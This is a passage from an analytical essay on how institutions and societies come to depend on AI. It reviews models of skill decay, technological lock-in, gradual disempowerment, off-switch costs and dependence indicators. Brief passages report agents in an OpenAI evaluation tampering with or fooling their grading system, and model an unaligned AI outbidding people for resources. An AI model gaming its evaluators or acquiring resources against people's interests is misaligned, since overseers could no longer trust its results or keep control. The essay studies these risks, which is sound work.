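*H* is people's skill and *D* is the share of their work they delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale. In the first equation, *α* sets how fast people learn, *β* sets how fast they forget, and *ε* is a small term that lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*γ*) and when others are delegating too (*δ*).

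With the paper's default values (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03, *ε* = 0.01), people with a skill of 0.8 improve if they delegate less than about a quarter of their work, and get worse if they delegate more. As they get worse, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate still more. The paper's assumptions therefore imply two stable outcomes whenever *K* is below 1. Depending on where they start, people end up either with full skill and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

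The capability threshold doesn't follow from the equations in the same way. In the equations, the high-skill outcome stops being stable only when *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues found a lower threshold, about 0.85, by simulating 100 workers over 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. They attribute the lower threshold to random ups and downs that push some workers past the point of no return early. But the simulated workers began with a skill of about 0.8, and delegating to AI is worthwhile only once it outperforms the worker, so the threshold may partly reflect that starting value. The simulation also assumes that AI can do 70 per cent of the tasks, a setting that appears in neither equation. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

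The evidence behind the forgetting rates is thin. For each of four fields, the researchers chose the rate that reproduced a single observed decline. One was the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, though that fall may have had other causes. Another came from a study of pilots in which 38 per cent failed certain tasks. The researchers treated this as a 38 per cent loss of skill, but that many pilots could fail after each had lost only a little skill. The model also fits maths scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but the researchers accept that this can't show what caused the scores to change.

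### How slow recovery would be, and what practice days would do

According to Park and colleagues, people who had lost a skill completely would take far longer to regain it than they took to lose it. Recovery takes 28 to 78 units of time in one part of the paper and about 2,000 in another. Solving the first equation with the default values gives about 92 units for skill to climb from 0 to 0.5 once the AI is gone, which is about as long as skill takes to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 when people delegate everything. The figure of 2,000 seems to come from assuming that people keep learning at their slow initial rate, whereas in the equation they speed up as they learn. The model therefore supports the claim that recovery is slow, but not the claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation.

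The paper recommends that people do 20 per cent of their work without AI, or one day in five. In the simulation with *K* at 0.9, this raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. That is a 92 per cent increase, but it is still less than a third of full skill and well below the 0.5 that the researchers treat as resilient. Skill passed 0.5 only when people worked without AI two days in five, which raised it to 0.528. Unplanned AI failures also helped, because they forced people to practise. Skill ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time.

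Practice days would have done little for the invented office, because even if they had kept each employee at five cases a day, eight employees could have decided only 40. The model accounts for how skilled workers are but not for how many of them an employer keeps.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) casts doubt on a single threshold. Its model also has people delegate more when AI outperforms them, and the paper proves that there are two stable outcomes. The boundary between them depends on both a person's starting skill and their starting reliance on AI. With one set of illustrative values, if a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.5, the person ends up losing the skill if they begin by delegating more than a third of the work. If both have a skill of 0.8, the limit is about 11 per cent. Better AI always enlarges the range of starting points that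 end in lost skill.

Huang and Vishnoi also show what happens if a rule fixes the delegated share, *p*, so that it can't creep upwards. Skill then settles at one level, wherever it began:

final skill = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

Δ measures how strongly skill decays without practice. If people delegate 80 per cent of their work, they end up with a skill of 0.11 when Δ is 2 and 0.50 when Δ is 0.25. Nobody has measured Δ for office work, so one AI-free day in five could be nearly useless or fairly effective at preserving skill.

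The same paper proves that people who start out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than they would have without it. The proof assumes that practice alone eventually makes everyone perfect, and so better than any AI in the model. That assumption is doubtful for tasks at which AI already beats the best people. For such tasks, the reason to preserve human skill is to have a fallback, since people wouldn't do the everyday work better than the AI.

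### Arthur's lock-in

The models so far look at individuals and what they practise. The economist Brian Arthur was interested in how one person's choice of technology changes the next person's. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined people choosing one after another between two new technologies, A and B. The payoff from each is:

payoff = *a* + *rn*

Here *a* is how much the person likes the technology to begin with, *n* is how many people have already adopted it, and *r* is the benefit each earlier adopter adds, for example by helping to improve the design.

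Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example with two technologies, A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half the people get 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first people follow their own preferences, and the lead shifts depending on who happens to choose next. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on and B can't catch up. Arthur called this lock-in. Chance decides which technology wins, and small taxes or subsidies can't change the result afterwards.

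Lock-in can leave everyone worse off than they could have been. In another of Arthur's examples, option A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while option B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and each later person chooses it too. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19, but B would be worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead. Everyone made the best choice available at the time, much as the finance committee did when it approved each year's saving.

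### The delegation and verification dilemma

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, revises Arthur's formula for a case in which a technology's results get worse as more people use it:

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

*U* is the benefit of using AI with little checking. *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *rn* is again the gain from doing what others do. Hila assumes *P* falls as *n* rises, because unchecked errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

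Suppose, for illustration, that quality starts at 10 and drops by 0.02 with each user, the effort *C* is 2, and each user adds *r* = 0.03 in convenience. With almost no other users, the benefit is 10/2, or 5. With 100 users, quality has fallen to 8, but the benefit has risen to 8/2 + 3, or 7. Each person now has more reason to use AI, although the work has become worse. In general, the benefit grows with each new user as long as *r* is larger than the quality lost per user divided by *C*.

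Hila also describes the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Two people can each check the AI's work or simply accept it. The best outcome for either is to accept while the other checks, followed by both checking, then both accepting, and last, being the only one who checks. Each gains by accepting whatever the other does, so both accept, even though both would be better off if both checked. They may do better if they deal with each other repeatedly and can talk about it. Hila therefore expects small groups to keep up standards more easily, and large ones to need rules from an institution. A stubborn minority who keep checking could also prevent the whole group from giving up on it.

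Given that order of preferences, the bad outcome follows by standard reasoning. But the paper assumes both the order and the fall in quality, and tests neither with data or a simulation. It is also inconsistent about quality, which falls from the first user in the formula but in the text may rise at first and fall only after adoption passes some critical level. Arthur had already shown that sensible choices can lock people into an inferior technology. Hila adds the idea that adoption itself might make the results worse.

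This addition fits some cases better than others. A GPS signal doesn't get less accurate when another phone company uses it, so Arthur's version describes satellite time well enough. The revised version may fit AI-written code better. Chen and Stratton found extra review work at firms with coding agents, which is consistent with the revised version but doesn't show that reviewers were getting worse at finding errors.

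### Institutions can see ahead

The comparison with animals may make drift seem more inevitable than it is, because a manager can foresee what an office would be like without its AI, whereas wolves could not foresee domestication. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a similar objection to Arthur. As Puffert explains, they argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome, and can coordinate, have good reason to avoid it. The supplier of the better technology could even sell it below cost to attract early adopters, then recover the money later. If people stay with an apparently inferior technology, that may be because switching would cost more than it is worth.

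Puffert replies that foresight is often poor when a technology is new, and that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives would have been worth. The cases also suggest that foresight doesn't help much if the people who have it can't act on it. Government researchers saw the danger in relying on GPS, but phone companies would have had to pay for the extra clocks. At the accounting firm, the people who could have acted didn't know there was a problem.

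Still, the objection is right that institutions, unlike mice, can avoid dependence by planning ahead. One mobile operator's backup clocks, for example, kept it running during the 2016 error. The animal comparison describes what tends to happen when nobody plans ahead, and it gives no reason to think that planning would fail.

### Suppliers court their users

Mice moved into granaries without anyone intending it, whereas AI companies work to get customers. Hila argues that because these companies profit from use, they have a reason to make their products seem trustworthy rather than easy to check. This looks more like the directed pathway, in which people set out to domesticate a species. Larson and Fuller say that people have produced most modern domestic animals this way in the past few hundred years. Pet golden hamsters, for example, descend from one brother and sister taken from the Syrian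 Desert in 1930. People on this pathway already knew what a domestic animal was like, and AI companies have similarly seen how hard it is for customers to leave older kinds of software.

A supplier may plan for a customer to depend on its AI system without the customer planning to. A company may work hard to sell a system to a council, but it doesn't decide whether the council replaces its retiring clerks, and those decisions can still be small and unplanned. Deliberate effort can also fail. Larson and Fuller note that gazelle hunters spared breeding females to keep up the herds, yet nobody ever domesticated gazelles. Similarly, Zhou's hospital unit gave up its colonoscopy software after a trial.

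Even so, this objection weakens the comparison more than the one about foresight does. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies, and the commensal pathway assumes something similar about people and animals. Both fit GPS timing, which the US government gave away and phone companies adopted for their own reasons. They fit a commercial AI product less well, because its seller may gain from the customer's exit cost and has little reason to help measure it.

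### Skills and budgets are not genes

Offices adapt through hiring, practice and budgets, not through genes as animal populations do. Park and colleagues still claim that their model's likeness to biology is more than a metaphor. They compare people who use AI with *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has permanently lost about 87 per cent of its ancestors' genes over some 200 million years. Unlike the bacterium, a clerk who has lost a skill can turn to a manual or a retired colleague to relearn it.

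Dependence doesn't require genetic change, though, as the cereal farmers show, and Lord and colleagues' criterion doesn't include it even for animals. The comparison therefore still explains how dependence arises, but it is a poor guide to how long dependence lasts.

Recovery should usually be easier for institutions, but they have to work at it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable while many together erode a skill. It treats bringing back the practice that AI displaced as a straightforward remedy in principle. *AI Debris* (2026) is more cautious, because an organisation that removes an AI system may lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in its own judgement. The two papers are compatible if enough people remain who can teach the work.

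An institution that has lost those people can hire others who learned the work elsewhere, but only while someone else is still training them. Larson and Fuller's account of domestic pigs offers a rough parallel. Pigs that farmers took to new regions interbred with the local wild boar and acquired some of their genes, which was possible only where there were still wild boar.

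## From single institutions to a whole society

The invented office would need three years to replace the 12 staff it had lost. Suppose 100 offices are in the same position, and the whole country trains only 100 suitable people a year. Replacing all 1,200 would take 12 years. Each finance committee may have been right that its own office could go back within three years, provided the others didn't try at the same time.

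Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much larger claim about what happens when many institutions turn to AI. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. **Need:** institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money and consent.
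2. **Substitution:** AI offers a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
3. **Competition:** firms and states that use the substitute displace those that don't.
4. **Reinforcement:** a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. **Irreversibility:** people eventually have too little influence left to recover it.

### Why institutions serve people at all

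Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to explain why someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee. Businesses supply it because customers have money, and most customers have money because they work. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday need for people influences institutions more than deliberate actions such as voting and boycotts do, but is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

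Their main evidence is the rentier state, a government that lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. An institution that needs people's work may also still treat them badly. Slaveholders needed the labour of the people they enslaved, who had little power to withhold it. The premise is therefore most convincing where people can refuse to work, pay or obey.

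### Substitutes and the pressure to use them

Earlier machines also replaced workers, and most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because those machines either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. AI could take over that decision too, which would leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into.

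This premise is a forecast, and the evidence so far varies by job. OpenAI's agents can finish many research tasks on their own, but replacing one of the two readers in Norway's breast screening with AI would save radiologists little time.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people would stop earning wages but finds the case for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated. It argues that people could live on shares or on taxes levied on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might stay rich this way. They call this relative disempowerment, because people would be comfortable but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces. They also cite a warning against relying on wealth alone, based on England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

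In theory, competition makes it hard to refuse to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on checking every AI decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government may fear falling behind another state. Firms and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first compete against teams of people and AI. The work of those teams could spread if they are more efficient, even if it reflects human values less well.

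But caution is a competitive disadvantage only when delegating to AI is profitable. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied produced more code with AI but did not finish proportionally more software, so a slower adopter may have lost little. A rule that binds every competitor can also protect the cautious ones. Kulveit and colleagues support requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone could fall behind.

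### Would people notice and resist?

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution corrects a failing one, it can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against any rule that would slow them down.

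Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for parties that promise to restrict AI. They will respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, and thinks the future could branch or reverse rather than slide steadily in one direction.

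The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks and balances and explain why they might fail. But their explanation doesn't show that resistance will fail. The tobacco industry, one of their own examples, used its money to influence policy and culture for decades, yet many governments eventually restricted smoking.

The last premise, irreversibility, has the least evidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of events that could produce it. Institutions treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the ability to judge the decisions, so they can't contest them. The paper is speculation about 2049, and each link could break, for instance if institutions retrained their staff.

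Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. Even extensive delegation doesn't meet it if people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone predicting it has to explain why all the realistic ways back would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

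### Why a working off switch might go unused

People can have full authority over an AI system and a working off switch, and still find the system too costly to turn off. Suppose an AI system schedules a country's freight, and officials suspect a fault that would do £100 billion of damage. They can prevent the damage by switching the system off for a month while they investigate. In the first year, depots still employ human planners, so a month without AI costs £1 billion, and switching it off makes sense if the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent. Ten years later the planners have gone and a month without AI costs £20 billion, so the chance has to be above 20 per cent.

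If the evidence puts the chance of a fault at 5 per cent, officials should switch the system off in the first year but leave it running in the tenth. The suspected fault is equally dangerous in both years and the switch works equally well, but the officials have lost some of their control because the fallback has decayed. Sienicki and Sienicki also list human dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough.

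The US government faced a smaller version of this problem when it gave the military six months to stop using Claude. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* compares AI to urban motorways. Some destroyed communities by cutting through neighbourhoods, but governments can't easily remove them because so many people now depend on them. The commentary predicts that AI will become similarly hard to remove because so many people will benefit from it and defend it.

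The difficulty of giving up an AI system matters most in an emergency. A government with several years' warning could train planners and switch the freight system off one region at a time. But it would have to start before the danger was urgent and pay for planners the freight companies didn't yet need.

### What happens when AI stops needing people

AI also depends on people, who now provide its chips, electricity, repairs and money. Two papers from November 2026 examine how people would fare as AI came to need them less. The Mercatus commentary argues that this dependence protects people, because an AI that wiped out humanity would soon face unpaid server bills and squirrels chewing through its cables.

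Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only in return for what they add to its output. Both sides can be better off than they would be without each other only if:

*θ* < 1 − *x*

Here *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and *x* is the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. This version assumes that *x* is also enough to keep people working. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter of the resources, so in Mohseni's formula *θ* must be below 0.75. If the AI could produce 80 per cent of its full output alone, it would give up at most 20 per cent of the resources, and people would be worse off than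 before AI.

Mohseni's main result is that people can't count on mutual benefit once they have no leverage. They have leverage if the AI needs what they supply, or if they can make it sufficiently worse off. Without leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI is sufficiently aligned with them, which in this model means it values their welfare for its own sake. The key assumption is that human leverage shrinks as AI improves. Mohseni defends this but doesn't derive it from the model, and acknowledges that AI might still need people if new tasks for them kept appearing.

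One objection is that an AI with no need for people would also have little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI with open-ended goals could outbid people for land, energy and materials without attacking anyone.

People's own dependence on AI may also weaken their bargaining position. In the model, bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if cooperation broke down, which can be less than they had before AI. Making a breakdown worse for people never raises their share in the model, and can lower it. Mohseni is thinking mainly of conflict and competition for resources, but a breakdown would also be worse for people if they could no longer run hospitals or freight without AI.

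### How dependence could favour helpful AI, and stop doing so

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model competition between families of AI systems. Each copy of a system can use all its resources to make more copies, or use some of them to provide a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. Helping people slows a family's growth in normal times. But copies that share software and infrastructure can all fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them. In the model, alignment therefore works like insurance against shared failures, and the families that devote the right amount of resources to it grow fastest in the long run.

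If people always restore the copies that helped and never the others, the share of aligned behaviour that competition favours is:

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

*p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation of AI, *c* is the fraction of resources used by helping, and *a* is the AI's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share of time the AI behaves helpfully is zero. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, an AI that can't restore itself behaves helpfully 20 per cent of the time. This drops to about 10 per cent when *a* is a tenth and to zero when *a* is about a fifth, so alignment can disappear long before AI is fully independent.

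The result depends on people helping the right copies. With the same numbers and an AI that can't restore itself, competition favours no alignment unless people restore helpful copies more than about 86 per cent of the time and other copies less than about 14 per cent. Telling the two apart could be hard. Lo and Zhao point to an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Checking AI also takes time and money, while everyone may share the benefits, so people have a reason to leave it to others.

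Lo and Zhao also find that competition may favour too little alignment for people to survive. In their model, people have some protection if AI can't restore itself, because a shrinking human population then weakens AI too. They assume that AI families spread according to how fast they grow, and they also assume a simple formula for AI's effect on human population growth instead of deriving one. Neither paper estimates from data how quickly AI is becoming independent of people. Their numbers illustrate how each mechanism works but don't predict when it would begin.

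### Could AI domesticate people?

Mohseni considers the objection that very unequal partners can live together for a long time, as people do with farm animals. Such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The need can end. Most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If AI controlled human reproduction, Mohseni writes, humans would be "the domesticated partner", but the paper doesn't predict that this will happen.

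Lord and colleagues would reject the phrase, since their definition of domestication excludes humans. They also object that people have used such labels to rank human groups as more civilised or as degenerate. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* points out that if domestication doesn't require deliberate breeding, humans can count as domesticated, because they too evolve in surroundings that people have made.

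A third definition fits Mohseni's use better. *What is domestication?* describes domestication as a partnership in which one species controls another's fitness, meaning its survival and reproduction, to gain resources or services. On this definition people haven't been domesticated, because no other species has controlled their fitness, and an AI that only wrote their letters and scheduled their freight wouldn't domesticate them either. The Mercatus commentary uses the word more loosely, for dependence and submission, and an institution can lose control of its work without being domesticated in any biologist's sense.

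Other biologists suggest that growing interdependence between people and AI might produce a new kind of organism. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg compare it to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. People might supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg stress that the idea is speculative and that the outcome will depend mostly on how societies and governments shape the relationship.

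Hochberg says such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because in many of life's great transitions the participants lost autonomy but formed more complex and stable organisms. That stability may not make up for what the participants lost. Mitochondria, for example, are the descendants of one of those microbes, and they lost control over themselves as most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus.

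A society that uses AI heavily is still far from being such an organism. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, combinations of people and AI would first have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination as a whole. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* doubts that even human societies have become individuals in this sense.

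### Electricity, farming and the power to choose

Dependence on a technology isn't bad in itself. Modern cities can't function for long without electricity, and the population ratchet left most farming societies unable to return to foraging, but few people would want to give up electricity or farming. The Mercatus commentary predicts that AI will bring benefits like those of engines and motors, which enriched billions of people even though road accidents have killed more than 350,000 Americans in a decade.

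People who depend on electricity can't give it up and live much as they do now, but they can still choose who owns the power stations, what fuel they burn and how much customers pay. They keep these choices partly because electricity can't replace people in voting, collecting taxes or commanding soldiers. AI could advise voters and do much of the work involved in collecting taxes and commanding soldiers, so dependence on it could affect how a society makes decisions as well as limit its options.

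Institutions' dependence on AI would cost a society its ability to choose collectively only if at least four things were true. Many essential institutions would have to lose their fallbacks together, so that none could borrow staff or skills from the others. AI would have to replace people in the roles that give them leverage, including as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voters, courts and protest movements would have to be unable to force a change even when most people wanted one. And rebuilding the fallbacks would have to be impossible even for a society willing to spend years on it.

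Satellite time comes closest to meeting the first condition, since so many American phone networks depend on the same signal, but Congress could still pay for another source. The Pentagon's use of AI in targeting is relevant to the second, because it could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs in war. But officials could still order Claude's removal, Anthropic could challenge the order in court, and the military could carry out most of it.

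## Indicators that would show dependence before a failure does

How many staff use AI, and how often, is easy to count but a poor measure of dependence. A hospital with enough practised radiologists to read every mammogram without AI could have the same usage figures as one that has lost half its mammogram readers.

The hypothetical office that leaves three posts empty each year would look successful in any report on adoption even as its fallback ratio falls from 1 to 0.32, because use stays high and savings grow. If it had kept all its people and their skills, it would have looked worse because it would have saved nothing.

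### What financial authorities collect

Financial authorities have begun trying to measure more than AI adoption. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a survey of the national authorities whose work the board coordinates, with 28 responses covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collect data on AI adoption, but fewer than half do so every year. The few that ask how critical an AI service is tend to rely on firms' own assessments. The board found little evidence that authorities examine in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

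The board proposes better indicators that authorities could use, including a register of critical AI services, a count of how many depend on a single supplier, and an estimate of how long firms would need to switch suppliers. These mostly concern suppliers, and none measures how much work a bank's staff could do without AI.

The board's report also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Such outages are unplanned removal tests. But a change in trading shows only that investors had been using ChatGPT, not that they couldn't trade without it.

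### Eight possible indicators

| Indicator | What to measure | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Speed and accuracy on a random sample of real work without AI | Managers, if they run tests |
| Fallback ratio | Work staff could do without AI, divided by work they must do | Managers and personnel departments |
| Time to restore service | Time from losing AI until the work meets the required standard again | Teams that plan for emergencies |
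| Time to change supplier | Time until a rival's system meets the required standard | IT and purchasing departments |
| Share on one supplier | Proportion of users, in an institution or a whole sector, who rely on one company | Purchasing departments, suppliers and regulators |
| Recruitment and training | Beginners who learn to do the work unaided, compared with people leaving | Personnel departments and professional bodies |
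| Overruling | How often staff reject or change the AI's output | Institutions or suppliers, in system logs |
| Willingness to work without AI | How many staff accept or avoid work without AI | Managers, from surveys and rotas |

No single department has all of this information. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that the committees that oversee AI in financial firms rarely share a register with the teams that plan for outages. A firm may therefore check an AI system for fairness and accuracy without asking which services would stop if it failed.

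### Unaided performance and the fallback ratio

A manager could measure staff's unaided performance by switching the AI off for a random sample of ordinary cases. The sample has to be large to detect a modest decline. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 unaided colonoscopies could plausibly have a true detection rate of about 17 to 34 per cent. A hospital couldn't tell from those examinations whether the doctor's rate had fallen by 6 percentage points, the drop researchers found in the Polish clinics.

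Managers could improve the test results by choosing easy cases or warning staff in time for them to practise. Staff could also cheat, as some participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. Even without such manipulation, testing individuals would not reveal unfilled posts, which were the invented office's main problem.

The fallback ratio is the most direct of the eight indicators because it includes both skill and staff numbers. However, an institution can count a fallback that wouldn't work in practice. Shelby gives the example of a financial firm whose chatbot answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre ready to take over. The firm could cut the centre's staff below the number needed and still list it as the fallback. Shelby calls such a fallback fictional, and argues that human oversight protects a service only if the people are there, can still do the work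 without AI and practise often enough.

An institution can also raise its ratio by counting less work as necessary. If the invented office declared only 40 of its 100 daily applications urgent, its ratio would rise from 0.32 to 0.8. This could be a sensible emergency plan if the other 60 applicants can safely wait, but the office would be no better at deciding applications.

### How long it would take to recover or switch

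British financial regulators already require firms to set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service, and to show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible emergency. Shelby wants firms to do the same for AI. A drill would then measure how long they take to restore a service without AI. Managers could make the result look better by holding the drill on a quiet morning with extra staff.

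A more serious weakness is that an AI system can fail without stopping. In another of Shelby's examples, a model that scores loan applications becomes less accurate as the firm takes on a new kind of customer. It still answers every request on time, so the firm records no outage and never starts timing one. Shelby therefore recommends also setting a minimum accuracy, below which the firm would treat the service as having failed.

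Estimates of how long it would take to switch AI suppliers can be badly wrong, as the Pentagon's unexpectedly quick move away from Claude suggests. Moving some real work to a rival would give a better estimate. An institution could sign a standby contract with a second supplier but never test it, and so look safer than it is.

*A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an independent researcher's essay, suggests examining computing power, models, data and software tools separately, because an institution has only as much control as its weakest layer allows. It also points out that OpenAI's services agreement lets the company make material changes to its policies on 30 days' notice. A customer that needed six months to switch might have to accept the new policies, or do without the service, for about five months. The notice period and the switching time are therefore more informative together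 than separately, but neither shows whether the customer could manage without AI altogether.

### Concentration on one supplier

The Financial Stability Board reports that when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms to name their AI model providers, the top three accounted for 18 per cent of those named in 2022 and 44 per cent in 2024. These shares measure how often firms named a provider, not how much work depended on it. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of the AI uses implemented by outside companies as highly material.

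Concentration can also be hidden. Suppose ten banks buy software from ten different companies, all of which use the same AI model. Each software company has a tenth of the market, but one fault in the model could affect every bank. A bank could also buy the same model under several brand names and appear to have spread its risk. The board proposes tracking how much of the other software that firms buy relies on AI, which would uncover some of these links. Only a regulator is likely to see the whole pattern, since each bank knows only its own suppliers.

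### Beginners as an early sign

A fall in recruitment can reveal a problem years before the fallback ratio does. Suppose people in a profession work for 30 years, with equal numbers at every career stage, and nobody loses any skill. If employers stop training beginners because AI does the junior work, recruitment falls to zero immediately. After five years, five-sixths of the workforce remains, so the ratio has dropped only from 1 to 0.83. It takes 15 years to reach 0.5, and by then employers would need many years to rebuild the profession.

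The number of trainees who can pass a test without AI is a better indicator than the total number of trainees. Beginners who use AI may finish their tasks without learning how to do them, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests, and an employer could call people trainees when they only supervise AI. The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking AI-related roles in financial firms, but this measures adoption. It would show that a bank was hiring AI specialists, not whether it had stopped teaching people to assess loans.

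### How often people overrule the AI

System logs can show how often staff overrule the AI, but not whether they were right to. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. One reviewer corrects all 20 mistakes, while another rejects 20 sound drafts and misses every mistake. Both overrule the AI 2 per cent of the time. The rate also depends on how managers treat staff who disagree with the system. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, has a checklist item that an AI system should not penalise users for rejecting its suggestions.

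Researchers have developed more informative measures while studying overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong or delegating work to AI when one shouldn't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, found that 16 of them measured the accuracy of people's final decisions. Ten measured whether people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and nine measured whether they kept their own answer when the reverse was true. Another measure, the weight of advice, applies to numerical estimates:

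weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If someone values a house at £200,000, the AI suggests £300,000, and the person settles on £250,000, the weight is 0.5.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these measures work less well for chatbots, because a person may consult a chatbot before forming any answer of their own, and a long reply can be partly right. They suggest planting errors in controlled tests and tracking whether people verify what they read. The invented office could mix 50 faulty drafts into its reviewers' work and count how many the reviewers caught, provided it removed the rest before they reached applicants. Managers could still inflate the count by planting obvious errors.

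Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out dependence. If an AI system were always right, accepting its answers would never be a mistake, but the people using it might still be unable to work without it.

### Willingness to work without AI

Asking staff to work without AI for a day and recording who avoids doing so takes little effort and may give an early warning. But it mainly measures reliance rather than dependence, as did programmers' reluctance to work without AI in METR's second trial. Staff may also respond the way they think their manager wants.

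There is far more data on how people talk to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It mainly looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. It also rated signs of "reliance and dependency" from none to severe. In severe cases, people wrote that they couldn't get through the day without the AI.

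According to Anthropic, severe reliance or dependency appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300, for severely distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for severely distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. These rates are low, but at 100 million chatbot conversations a day, 1 in 2,500 would mean 40,000 conversations a day showing severe reliance or dependency.

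The study is a poor guide to dependence at work. It excluded purely technical conversations and rated each conversation separately instead of following people over time. Someone who couldn't do their job without Claude might never mention it. The ratings came from another Claude model, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

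In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. An institution that monitored only staff satisfaction with its AI tools could therefore miss a problem or mistake it for success.

### Counting the steps that AI saves

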